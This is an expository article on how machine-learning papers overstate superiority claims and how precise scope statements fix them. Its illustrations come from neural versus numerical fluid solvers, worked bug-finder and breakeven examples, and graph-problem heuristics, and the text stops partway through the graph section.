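# Overstated superiority claims in machine-learning papers, and what precise scope statements say instead

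## What a superiority claim asserts and what a scope statement adds

A superiority claim in a machine-learning paper states that one method does better than another method or group of methods. Such papers commonly propose a new model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and compare it with an older method, called the comparator or baseline. The baseline may be an earlier model or a tool that engineers and scientists have used for decades, such as a numerical solver for the equations of fluid flow or a docking program, which predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein. Researchers run both methods on a set of test problems, often a public set with fixed scoring rules (a benchmark), and summarise the result in the abstract with a sentence like "our model outperforms existing tools".

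The scope of a claim is the set of tasks, inputs, comparators and conditions to which its authors mean it to apply. A claim is overstated when its wording is stronger or broader than the paper's own evidence, not merely because the experiments were limited. Researchers who use language models to check scientific papers have defined this more precisely. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) instructs its judges to count a claim as overstated if the results support only a weaker or narrower version, for instance because the claim extends to untested settings. Repeating the authors' verdict elsewhere in the paper does not count as evidence for it. *RIGOURATE* (2026) has a middle grade, "partially overstated", for claims that the evidence supports only in part. That grade fits the usual superiority claim, because the new model generally did outperform at least one comparator.

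Researchers have complained about loose claims in artificial intelligence since at least 1976, when Drew McDermott accused the field of lacking self-discipline. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) renewed the complaint for deep learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They described four habits: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify the source of an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. They included their own papers among the examples and only speculated that the habits were spreading. The second habit bears most directly on superiority claims. Melis and colleagues had re-examined a series of advances credited to new network designs and found that they came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts. With equal tuning, a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best.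 The original papers reported real numbers but were wrong about what had produced the better results.

### What the sentence leaves out

The claim "our model outperforms existing tools" doesn't specify a task class, meaning the population of problems from which the test problems came. Anyone repeating the test would need this to know which problems to use. "Finding bugs" is too loose, but a second team could sample from "C functions of at most fifty lines from open-source projects".

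Readers also need to know what input each method is given and any limits on its size or kind. A bug finder that can read a whole program has an easier job than one that sees only a single function, so a comparison between the two partly reflects the difference in input.

A claim of superiority over "existing tools" doesn't name the tools. There are usually only a few, sometimes just one, and each has a version number and a configuration. The claim also omits the resource budget, which includes running time, hardware, training data and human effort. Human effort is the easiest to forget. A team may spend months adjusting its own model and an afternoon installing the comparator. A claim of greater speed also means little unless both methods reach similar accuracy. The success criterion is missing too, meaning the measure and threshold used to decide whether an output is good.

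A scope statement is a sentence or short passage that specifies the task class, input conditions, comparator, resource budget and success criterion. The word "outperforms" leaves these out. It also leaves out the size of the difference, with its uncertainty, and the cases where the new method loses, both of which should be reported with the result. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) gives the example of a complex deep model with 97% accuracy on a problem where a simple linear classifier reaches 95%. A paper that mentions only the 97% oversells the deep model, and the linear classifier may be the better choice. If a model gains ten points on three of every ten problems and drops two points on the other seven, its average advantage is 1.6 points, but it is the worse choice on most of the problems. In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe urged their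 colleagues to ask "under what circumstances won't it work?", a question Lipton and Steinhardt thought worth repeating thirty years later.

### From the tested claim to the broad claim

The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let A be the new model and B the comparator. The testers draw n problems, x₁ to xₙ, from a task class D, and s is the score that a method earns on a problem. I stands for the input conditions and R for the resource budget. The tested claim is that the average difference in score is above zero:

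(1/n) · Σᵢ [ s(A, xᵢ; I, R) − s(B, xᵢ; I, R) ] > 0

The broad claim, which most readers will take from "our model outperforms existing tools", looks like this:

for every tool T in E: the average over all x in W of [ g(A, x) − g(T, x) ] > 0

Here E is the set of all established tools, W is a wider class of problems that contains D, and g is whatever the reader means by "good". The terms I and R no longer appear. This version is already lenient, because it requires only that A be better on average, so A can still do worse on individual problems.

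A superiority claim goes beyond a scope statement in four ways. It extends the result from the sample to a class and from one comparator to all tools, replaces a specific measure with "better", and drops the stated conditions. Authors can justify each of these steps, but each requires its own kind of evidence.

Extending a result from a sample to a wider class takes two steps. The first is from the n test problems to the class D, which statistics can justify if the problems are independent draws from D, though often they are not. Minhas and colleagues describe protein datasets in which many entries are close relatives; a random split puts some relatives into the training data and others into the test data, so the score partly reflects memorization. The second step, from D to the wider class W, is harder because a confidence interval for D gives no information about problems outside D. The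 word "generalization" obscures the difference because, as Lipton and Steinhardt point out, it has both a technical sense, from training data to test data, and a looser sense, from one population to another or from an experiment to the world. They object on this ground to the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had low error on test images drawn from the same distribution as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to deal with whatever comes into the clinic. They preferred a paper that limited its claim of beating humans to ImageNet, a particular image-labelling task, though they add that this care made little difference to press coverage.

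To extend a claim of superiority over B to all tools, researchers must either test the others or show that B is the best of them. The danger is a weak baseline, a comparator that performs worse than the best available tool or than the same tool properly configured. This can happen in many ways, several of which need no bad intent. Researchers may pick an old program or one that was never meant for the task. They may search hard for their own model's best settings and leave the comparator on its defaults, train the two on different data, or allow the comparator less computation. With language models, they may refine the prompt for one system and spend little time on the other's. Minhas and colleagues call a comparison fair only if all methods get the same level of optimization. That is correct but incomplete, because "the same level" is hard to define when one method has three settings and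 the other has three hundred. In information retrieval, the study of search engines, Armstrong and colleagues found in 2009 that researchers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines, and that the long run of reported improvements did not add up to any real gain.

A claim that one model is "better" needs more than one measure because each measure fits some uses and misleads in others. If 2% of people have a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 98% of the time. Minhas and colleagues use this example to show how accuracy fails when one outcome is rare. They also describe a biologist who wants to cut millions of candidate proteins down to a handful and needs the right ones near the top of the list, which an overall accuracy figure does not show. Averages over many benchmarks have other problems. When gains are narrow or inconsistent, *Position* (2026), a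 paper about "state of the art" claims, recommends claiming only what was measured, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", and reporting win rates and effect sizes alongside the claim.

Omitting the test conditions is the least conspicuous step because it requires no false statement. The methods section gives the inputs and the budget, but the abstract leaves them out, usually along with the date. Comparators get new versions, and commercial models change without notice, so a result applies primarily to the week of the test. In a checklist for authors, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes existence proofs from general claims. An existence proof shows only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one specific time. Expecting the same behaviour at a future date is a general claim, and so is crediting the model with a lasting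 ability because of what it did, as the word "outperforms" does.

### Why "X outperforms Y" sounds like a general truth

Linguists and psychologists call sentences of this kind generics. A generic is a present-tense generalization without a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some", as in "statins reduce cardiovascular events" or "birds lay eggs". Psychologists gave people sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and found that readers took them to cover nearly all lorches. Yet people judged the same sentences true when only 10% or 30% of the lorches had purple feathers. People therefore accept a generic on little evidence but take it to apply to nearly every case.

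Generic comparisons also tolerate exceptions. Nickel (2010), in *Generic Comparisons*, studied sentences like "girls do better than boys in grade school" and noted that their truth conditions are relatively weak. People can still accept that sentence when many boys do better than many girls. "Our model outperforms existing tools" has a similar form, and researchers can defend it in a similar way. If a reader finds a better tool, or a kind of input on which the model fails, they can treat it as an exception.

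Lemeire's *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* argues that a generic statement can mean something quite exact among specialists. The paper titled "Americans overestimate social class mobility" compared the average estimate in a sample with the actual level, so its title reports a population average and does not imply that any given American probably overestimates. A machine-learning specialist may likewise read "A outperforms B" as including "on average, on the usual benchmark". This reading is a natural extension of Lemeire's theory, which leaves comparative sentences aside, but it works only for readers who know which qualifications to add.

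Some readers take a broader claim from the same words than others do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in a generic, past-tense or hedged version, and asked them to rate how widely the finding applied on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by about a third of a point and half a point respectively. Two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, read them more broadly than laypeople did. Less reassuringly for machine learning, ratings from scientists in other fields, including engineers, did not differ significantly from laypeople's, although that group was smaller than the study's design called for. None of the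 test sentences was a superiority claim, so the effects may differ in size for such claims, though their direction is probably the same.

An author can be cautious without losing credibility, at least when the caution takes the right form. Participants found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics (by 0.05 of a point), while versions with "might" or "the study suggests" lost 0.14. One respondent complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". This fairly describes an ungrounded qualification, which is a caveat that the available evidence doesn't support and that only makes a claim harder to fault.

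Authors also do not seem to save generics for their best-supported findings. *How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) describes a study of 1,149 psychology articles that found no association between generic language and sample size. According to the figure Lemeire cites, 89% of the articles contained at least one generic statement. Closer to machine learning, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies of explainable AI, systems meant to make a model's decisions understandable to people. They found at least one conclusion about users or people in general in 68.2% of the papers. Papers with broad conclusions did not have significantly larger samples, but the result was close to the significance threshold (p = .061), and an association did appear when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their count is also strict, since one broad sentence put a paper in the "generalized"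 group even if its other sentences were careful.

That strictness is defensible, because stating a limitation in one part of a paper does not seem to prevent broader claims in another. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found that researchers made generalized claims in more than 52% of articles despite reporting limits on how far their results generalize. Summaries can then broaden the claims further. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested ten language models and found that many extended results beyond what the source text claimed.

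Peters and Carman recommend qualifiers and the past tense, and their appendix applies both to a superiority claim. The original paper said that a system called CX-ToM "significantly outperforms baselines in improving human understanding of the underlying classification model". In their version, it "significantly outperformed baselines" in improving "many people's understanding". This narrows the claim about people, which was their concern. But the baselines are still unnamed, and a reader still cannot tell what the participants saw or how anyone measured understanding. The past tense undoes part of the step from sample to class but none of the other three steps.

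### An invented example: two bug finders

In a hypothetical test, a team compares a model trained to find faults in short C functions with an established bug-finding tool. The test set contains 10,000 functions, half of them faulty. The model detects 68% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 20% of the fault-free functions. The tool detects 55% and raises a false alarm on 10%.

With equal numbers of faulty and sound functions, accuracy is the average of the share of faulty functions flagged and the share of sound functions not flagged. That gives (68 + 80) / 2 = 74% for the model and (55 + 90) / 2 = 72.5% for the tool. The team writes that its model "outperforms existing bug-finding tools."

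Fewer than half the functions in working code are faulty. Suppose that one in a hundred has a fault and that both methods keep the same rates. Sound functions then dominate the average, so the model's accuracy is 0.01 × 68 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.9%, and the tool's is 0.01 × 55 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.7%.

| | Model | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 68% | 55% |
| Sound functions flagged | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy, half the functions faulty | 74.0% | 72.5% |
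| Accuracy, one in a hundred faulty | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| False alarms per fault found, one in a hundred faulty | 29 | 18 |

If p is the share of faulty functions, the model's lead in accuracy is 0.13p − 0.10(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds about 43%. The model came out ahead because the team chose a test set in which half the functions were faulty, perhaps just for convenience.

Accuracy is a poor success criterion on the realistic mix, because a program that never flags anything would be 99% accurate, ahead of both the model and the tool. The tool's higher accuracy there therefore doesn't show that it is better. In 10,000 such functions, the model would find 68 of the 100 faults and the tool 55, but the model would also raise 990 more false alarms, about 76 for each extra fault it found. A team that writes software for pacemakers might gladly accept that, while a small web shop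 would probably switch the model off within a week.

The 1.5-point lead on the original test also has a margin of error. If exactly one of the two methods was right on 2,550 of the 10,000 functions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. With 1,000 functions and the same proportions, it would run from −1.6 to 4.6, and the team could not say which method was more accurate even on the half-and-half class it had sampled.

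Some further invented details complete the record: the functions came from open-source projects and had at most fifty lines, the tool was version 4.1 with default settings, both methods saw one function at a time and had ten seconds for each on the same machine, and the model had trained on 200,000 labelled functions. The test would then justify this:

> We tested our model and version 4.1 of the tool, with the tool's default settings, on 10,000 C functions of at most 50 lines from open-source projects. Half of the functions were faulty. The model classified 74.0% correctly and the tool 72.5% (difference 1.5 points, 95% interval 0.5 to 2.5). We ran both on the same machine, one function at a time, with a limit of ten seconds per function. The model had also been trained on 200,000 labelled functions. It detected 68% of the faulty functions, compared with 55% for the tool, but it also wrongly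 flagged 20% of the sound functions, compared with 10% for the tool. If these rates hold elsewhere, the tool is more accurate wherever fewer than about 43% of functions are faulty.

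## Neural networks against numerical solvers for fluid equations

A partial differential equation links how fast a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. The equations of fluid flow have this form, and engineers solve them to predict the air pressure on a car or the behaviour of plasma in a fusion reactor. Except in a few simple cases, nobody can write the solution as a formula, so a numerical solver approximates it. The solver divides space into cells and time into short steps, stores a few numbers for each cell, such as velocity and pressure, and calculates each step from the one before.

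Users of a solver can trade accuracy for speed. Halving the cell width in a two-dimensional problem quadruples the number of cells. Many solvers also need time steps half as long, because the calculation becomes unstable if the fluid crosses more than about one cell per step. The total work then rises eightfold, while the error of a typical second-order method falls to about a quarter. Conversely, moving from a 256 × 256 grid to a 64 × 64 grid cuts the work by a factor of about 64, which is worthwhile for anyone who needs only a rough answer.

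A neural solver replaces some or all of these steps with a trained network. Researchers run a numerical solver many times and train the network to reproduce its results. The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator, which Zongyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each layer splits the flow into waves of different lengths, drops the shortest ones, multiplies the rest by learned weights and converts the result back to a flow field. One pass through the network can cover a time interval that a numerical solver needs many small steps to cover. Li's team reported that the operator was "up to three orders of magnitude faster compared to traditional PDE solvers".

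### A review of 76 superiority claims

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how many claims that neural networks outperform numerical solvers for fluid equations came from a fair comparison. McGreivy had been optimistic about AI in physics, but the results disappointed him when he tried it on real problems. He drew on that experience in his essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*.

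They began by listing every author they knew in the area and going through the titles each had published since 2016. They then checked all the articles citing either of two key papers, followed up references, and added the co-authors of each relevant article to the list. The search, which ended on 1 April 2023 and left out weather models (covered in a later section), produced 258 authors and 358 candidate articles. Of these articles, 82 used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in such as the number of grid cells, with that of a standard numerical method. Seventy-six of the 82 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported losing to it, and two reported similar or mixed results.

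McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 claims by two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Li's team had timed their network at 0.005 seconds on a 256 × 256 grid and the numerical solver at 2.2 seconds, 440 times as long. But the solver, which they had also used to generate the training data, was more accurate than the network. On a coarser grid, it would have run faster and, like the network, made larger errors. Without this rule, a researcher could claim a large speedup just by running the same solver on a coarser grid. Pictures in which the network's solution looks like the solver's don't establish equal accuracy, because a coarse-grid solution often looks like a fine-grid one too.

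The other rule is to compare against an efficient numerical method. Numerical methods for the same equation can differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and the best choice depends on the equation, how smooth the solution is and how large the problem is. Even specialists find it hard to predict which method will be most efficient.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Twenty-five used an inefficient solver. The other 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule, though McGreivy and Hakim suspected that some of them also used inefficient solvers. Two more articles got a warning, and 14 passed. The articles that passed reported modest speedups. The only speedups they gave as numbers were 2, 4.1 and 4 to 5 times, while articles that failed reported gains of up to a million times.

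These verdicts involve judgement by two people, McGreivy and Hakim, who passed an article whenever they were unsure. For example, one team had argued that a usually slow method was the right comparator for real-time computer graphics, and the reviewers accepted the comparison because they found the argument plausible. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Authors agreed with the verdicts in seven replies, disagreed in six and supplied further information in two. The reviewers changed six of their 76 entries as a result.

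### Ten comparisons run again

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison with a stronger solver for ten of the articles, and the learned method did worse than the stronger solver in seven. Seven of the ten reruns appear below. The advection equation describes something carried along by a current, and Burgers' equation is a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid. Many flow solvers solve Poisson's equation at every time step to find the pressure.

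| Problem and learned method | Published result | Result against the stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2D flow, Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D flow, network inside a coarse solver | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| 1D advection, operator network | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers, physics-informed operator network | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
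| 1D Burgers, learned discretization | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
| 1D Burgers, network correcting a low-order solver | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| 2D Poisson, learned solver | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

Much of the change came from running a good method on a very coarse grid. In the advection case, the original baseline took 9 milliseconds on a grid of 100 points in space and 100 in time. McGreivy and Hakim reached similar accuracy in 0.06 milliseconds with 13 cells, using a discontinuous Galerkin method, which stores a small curve in each cell instead of a single value. In the Fourier neural operator comparison, a grid of 7 × 7 cells was enough.

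The network inside a coarse solver came from a team that later found much the same as the reviewers. When the team repeated its experiment with a spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, that solver beat both the original comparator and a similar learned method.

The sevenfold figure compares a network running on a GPU, a processor well suited to neural networks, with a numerical solver running on a laptop's ordinary processor. McGreivy and Hakim think such mixed comparisons can be fair, but they ask authors to justify them. The reruns are also a non-random sample, mostly of highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where spectral and Galerkin methods do especially well. Seven losses in ten is therefore a poor estimate of how often learned solvers would lose across the field.

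### Speed as a selectively reported result

Weak baselines make the published results look better than they are. McGreivy and Hakim argue that the literature also leaves out bad results. They base this mainly on a comparison of the 76 articles that claimed superiority with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train by penalizing violations of the equation. These networks usually need hours or days to reach good accuracy on a problem that a standard solver finishes in minutes or less. McGreivy and Hakim reason that the researchers in these 60 studies must have known this, because they had run standard solvers to check their networks' accuracy.

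In the first group, 80% of the abstracts (61 of 76) reported speed relative to a standard solver, compared with 8% (5 of 60) in the second.

Part of that gap comes from how the groups were chosen. Articles had to compare speed somewhere to enter the first group, but not the second. Among articles that mentioned relative speed at all, the shares that did so in the abstract were much closer, at 61 of 76 and 5 of 7. The stronger evidence is that 53 of the 60 physics-informed articles never gave the comparison anywhere, although most of them were about making such networks faster. Some authors may have left it out because specialists already knew the answer, but a newcomer who read all 60 articles would rarely have come across it.

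Other evidence supports the same conclusion. McGreivy and Hakim classified 232 abstracts that reported machine-learning results for fluid equations. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Some authors gave running times for certain equations but not for others. Three articles compared the network with a strong solver in the main text but with a weaker one in the abstract.

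McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof. They also limit their conclusions to fluid-related equations and to forward problems, in which the user knows the starting conditions and wants the resulting flow. Learned methods may do better or worse at inverse problems, such as inferring an unknown material property from measurements. McGreivy and Hakim's search may have missed articles with few citations, and it did not cover networks published after April 2023.

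Papers from 2026 that discuss the review accept its main point. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) uses it as the standard example of exaggeration through weak baselines, and puts much of the blame on authors from outside fluid mechanics who don't know which numerical method to choose. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), who design neural solvers themselves, concede in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* that even a small Fourier neural operator, with half a million parameters, is only marginally faster than a highly optimized solver. They consider the very large networks now popular too slow to compete. The remaining disagreement is mostly about harder problems.

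### How many solves repay the training

A speedup per solve leaves out the computation needed to generate training data with the numerical solver and train the network on it. That computation may be worthwhile if the network will be used for a million solves, but is probably wasted if it will be used for fifty. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff, building on a formula that McGreivy and Hakim had proposed but not used.

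Let B be the one-off cost of the network, made up of the cost of generating the training data plus the cost of training. Let C_inference be the cost of one solution from the trained network. The cost of N solutions is then

network: B + N · C_inference

The numerical solver has no training cost, but its cost per solution depends on its settings. Let C_matched be the cost of the cheapest setting whose error is no larger than the network's. The solver's total is

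solver: N · C_matched

The network is cheaper when B + N · C_inference < N · C_matched, or equivalently when N · (C_matched − C_inference) > B. The two totals are equal at the breakeven count:

N* = B / max(C_matched − C_inference, 0)

The "max" covers the case where the network uses at least as much compute per solution as the matched solver. The denominator is then zero, so N* is infinite and the network never makes up for the compute spent on training, however many solutions it produces.

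In an invented example, generating the data and training the network take 360,000 seconds (100 hours), the matched solver takes 2.0 seconds per solution, and the network takes 0.2. The network saves 1.8 seconds per solution, so it breaks even at N* = 360,000 / 1.8 = 200,000 solves. An engineer who needs 50,000 solutions would spend 370,000 seconds with the network and 100,000 with the solver, even though the network is "ten times faster" per solution. For a million solutions, the network would take 560,000 seconds and the solver 2,000,000, which makes the network about 3.6 times faster overall.

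The breakeven count in this example also depends heavily on which solver the network is compared with. If the team had timed a needlessly accurate solver that takes 20 seconds, they would have calculated a breakeven count of about 18,000 solves, about one-eleventh of the correct figure. If a better method matched the network's accuracy in 0.25 seconds, the count would rise to 7.2 million.

Zhang and colleagues measured the count for eight networks on four main problems, running the networks and the solvers on the same type of GPU. Three of the problems are standard tests: fluid flow (Navier–Stokes), a chaotic equation (Kuramoto–Sivashinsky) and a pair of reacting chemicals (Gray–Scott). They are set on a square with periodic edges, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. The fourth, BreakFlow, is flow past several rectangular obstacles. The table shows two of the networks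 at the largest budget, 64,000 seconds for the periodic problems and 420,000 for BreakFlow. FFNO is a refined Fourier neural operator, and Poseidon-T is a small network that its developers had already trained on other fluid data.

| Problem | One full simulation | FFNO: average error | FFNO: N* | Poseidon-T: average error | Poseidon-T: N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 0.04 s | 0.14% | 1,630,000 | 0.01% | 1,490,000 |
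| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.07 s | 0.18% | 7,350,000 | 0.16% | 2,680,000 |
| Gray–Scott | 0.48 s | 3.9% | 396,000 | 0.15% | 136,000 |
| BreakFlow | 137 s | 11.2% | 3,070 | 7.0% | 3,480 |

The counts for the periodic problems are so high because a numerical solver on a GPU takes only a fraction of a second, which leaves the network very little time to save. The counts also depend on the accuracy the user wants. With a budget of only 1,000 seconds, FFNO on the Navier–Stokes problem had an average error of 0.73% and broke even after about 32,000 solves. A budget 64 times as large cut the error to a fifth and raised the count fiftyfold. Some networks never broke even. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky problem, for example, EddyFormer was slower at every budget than the solver that matched its accuracy.

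All these counts make the networks look somewhat better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues left the search for good training settings out of B. They also left out the earlier training of networks such as Poseidon-T, reasoning that its computation is spread over many later users.

They still draw a hopeful conclusion, which they describe as more optimistic than that of McGreivy and Hakim. The number of solves needed to break even fell as the problems got harder. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation at the largest budget, FFNO never broke even in one dimension, but needed 7.3 million solves in two and about 94,000 in three. On BreakFlow, its count fell from about 8,800 for the gentlest flows to 2,500 for the fastest. As difficulty increased, the computation required by the matched solver grew much faster than that required to run the network, which is a good reason to expect the trend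 to continue for a while.

But the errors grew too, and FFNO's average error was 28% for the fastest BreakFlow cases. Its worst error on any BreakFlow test was 545%, whereas predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%. An engineer searching for the best design may well run into such a case. When Zhang and colleagues matched the solver to the worst error instead of the average, FFNO's BreakFlow count rose from about 3,070 to 28,000.

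The BreakFlow result also depends heavily on one solver. Dividing the budget by the count gives a saving of 137 seconds per solve for FFNO. A full simulation takes that long, so a solver allowed an 11% error was hardly any faster than one at full resolution. For the more accurate Poseidon-T, the figure is 121 seconds. By the definition of C_matched, a stricter accuracy requirement can't make the solver faster, so these counts must be approximate. Zhang and colleagues sped up the solver by coarsening its mesh and lengthening its time steps. A different numerical method might give rough answers much faster, as happened in most of McGreivy and Hakim's reruns.

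Other researchers have begun to use the count to check published claims. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) describes a retest of a learned solver for heat conduction, diffusion and slow viscous flow. The original study had included no classical solver, so the testers ran one on the same machine as the network. When they timed the whole procedure, the network never caught up with the classical solver. When they timed only the pass through the network, it would have needed about 16 million solves to catch up.

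### Ahead at moderate accuracy, behind at high accuracy

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, asked only whether the breakeven count N* is finite, not how large it is. They compared the computation needed for one more answer at a given accuracy and left out the computation needed for data and training, as if the network would answer an unlimited number of queries. They chose this setting because it favours the networks.

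They tested variants of the Fourier neural operator on three problems, each against a solver suited to it. On all three, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the numerical solvers did better at high accuracy, mainly because the networks could not reach that accuracy.

The first problem was the seepage of water through porous rock. The networks were compared with a multigrid solver, which works on several grids of different fineness at once and is close to the best possible method for this equation. The networks had errors between 0.5% and 10%. In that range they were slightly faster than multigrid on ordinary processors, and about ten times faster again on a GPU. They did more arithmetic than multigrid, but of a kind that modern hardware carries out very efficiently. Huang and Stuart timed multigrid on a single processor core and not on a GPU, so the larger speedup is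 partly due to the difference in hardware.

The second problem was two-dimensional flow in a periodic square, against a spectral solver. Here both methods ran on both kinds of hardware, and the network was roughly ten times faster on each, with errors of around 1%. It replaced the many short time steps in each unit of time with a single learned step. The speedup is fairly close to the sevenfold one that McGreivy and Hakim found for the original Fourier neural operator on the same type of flow. But errors built up when the network continued from its own predictions for 30 steps.

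For the third problem, the pressure of air on the surface of a car, the comparator was OpenFOAM, a program that engineers use widely in industry. Huang and Stuart tabulated its runtimes, averaged over six car shapes:

| OpenFOAM setting | Mesh cells | Processor cores | Runtime | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mesh, 7,000 iterations | 22.4 million | 256 | 6,444 s | reference |
| Large mesh, 2,000 iterations | 22.4 million | 256 | 1,860 s | 12.1% |
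| Medium mesh, 1,000 iterations | 3.0 million | 32 | 922 s | 18.2% |
| Small mesh, 1,000 iterations | 0.44 million | 4 | 547 s | 25.9% |

The best network had an error of 12.0%, about the same as the large mesh after half an hour on 256 cores, and it was much faster. It also had an easier task, because it predicted only the surface pressure, whereas OpenFOAM computed the air flow all around the car. Predicting only the pressure is sensible when a designer needs nothing else. The two errors are not strictly comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured the network's error against an existing public dataset and OpenFOAM's against their own long simulations. The network's errors also varied a lot between cars, and the largest was for an unusually tall one.

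More training data did not make up the difference at high accuracy. In the seepage problem, going from 1,000 to 8,000 training examples reduced the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, halving the error again would take about ten times as much data. Enlarging the network as well reduced the error only to 0.47%. With the numerical solver, a user can reduce the error by refining the grid.

### A title that overstates in the other direction

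Researchers who favour classical methods can overstate their results too. Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Numerical PDE Solvers Outperform Neural PDE Solvers*, but their "numerical solver" is DeepFDM, a model they also trained on data. It has the form of a standard finite-difference scheme, which estimates rates of change from the differences between neighbouring grid points, and training fills in the unknown coefficients of the equation. They did not test an off-the-shelf numerical solver or compare running times at equal accuracy.

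DeepFDM predicted solutions to five equations much more accurately than three neural networks. Its average squared errors were 8 to 36 times smaller than those of the Fourier neural operator, the best of the three, and it needed about a twelfth as many passes through the training data. But DeepFDM had a built-in short list of possible terms that included the right ones for every test equation, while the networks had to learn everything from examples. This large difference probably explains much of the result. The finding is still useful to anyone who knows roughly which equation governs the data.

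The tests covered only equations that change over time and describe a single quantity. Chatain and colleagues left out Stokes flow and Darcy flow (the seepage problem above), both from the original Fourier neural operator work, because DeepFDM could not represent them. The abstract also says that DeepFDM has 5 to 50 times fewer parameters than the other models, but one of them, a ResNet, had 3,960 parameters to DeepFDM's 20,484. A title that matched the experiment would be something like "A trainable finite-difference model predicts five time-dependent equations more accurately than three neural networks".

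### Rewriting the thousandfold claim

The claim for the Fourier neural operator named neither the equation nor the solver, and it compared the two methods at different accuracies. McGreivy and Hakim's rerun would support this instead:

> We compared a trained Fourier neural operator with a second-order discontinuous Galerkin solver on the two-dimensional incompressible Navier–Stokes equations in a periodic square. We coarsened the solver's grid to 7 × 7 cells to match the network's accuracy. The network, running on a GPU, was then about seven times faster than the solver running on a laptop CPU. We did not time both on the same hardware. The comparison excludes the time spent generating the training data and training the network.

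If the authors added that cost and the two times per solve, readers could work out the breakeven count for themselves.

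## Graph neural networks against greedy algorithms for hard graph problems

McGreivy and Hakim traced most of the inflated claims about fluid solvers to weak baselines. In a dispute over graph problems, the choice of test problems mattered as much as the choice of baseline.

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edges between them. For example, if each node is a job for one machine and an edge joins any two jobs that overlap in time, the machine can do all the jobs in any independent set. The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest such set. The maximum cut problem is to split the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

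Suppose a graph has five nodes, A to E, and six edges: A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E. Its largest independent set is {C, D, E}. Its largest cut puts A and B in one group and C, D and E in the other, which cuts every edge except A–B. No split can cut all six edges, because A, B and D form a triangle and at least two of its corners must be in the same group.

The number of subsets grows from 32 for five nodes to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Both problems are NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the number of nodes. In practice people use heuristics, which find good answers but don't guarantee the best one.

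Degree-based greedy is one of the simplest heuristics for independent sets. A node's degree is its number of edges. The algorithm picks a node with the lowest degree, adds it to the set, deletes it and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes remain. In the example it starts with C, which has one edge, and deletes C and A. That leaves B with two edges and D and E with one each. It picks D, deletes D and B, and finally picks E, which gives the largest possible set. A cruder version picks nodes at random. If it started with A, it would delete all the other nodes and stop with a set of one node.

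### Turning the problem into a loss

A graph neural network is a network in which each node repeatedly updates a list of numbers by combining it with its neighbours' lists. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, used one to search for independent sets and cuts. They began by writing the problem as a score to minimize. Let xᵢ be 1 if node i is in the set and 0 if it is not. For independent sets, the score is

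H = −Σᵢ xᵢ + P · Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ xᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over the edges and P is a penalty, which they set to 2. Each chosen node lowers the score by 1, and each edge between two chosen nodes raises it by 2. In the example, {C, D, E} scores −3. Adding B would bring the score to −4 + 2 · 2 = 0.

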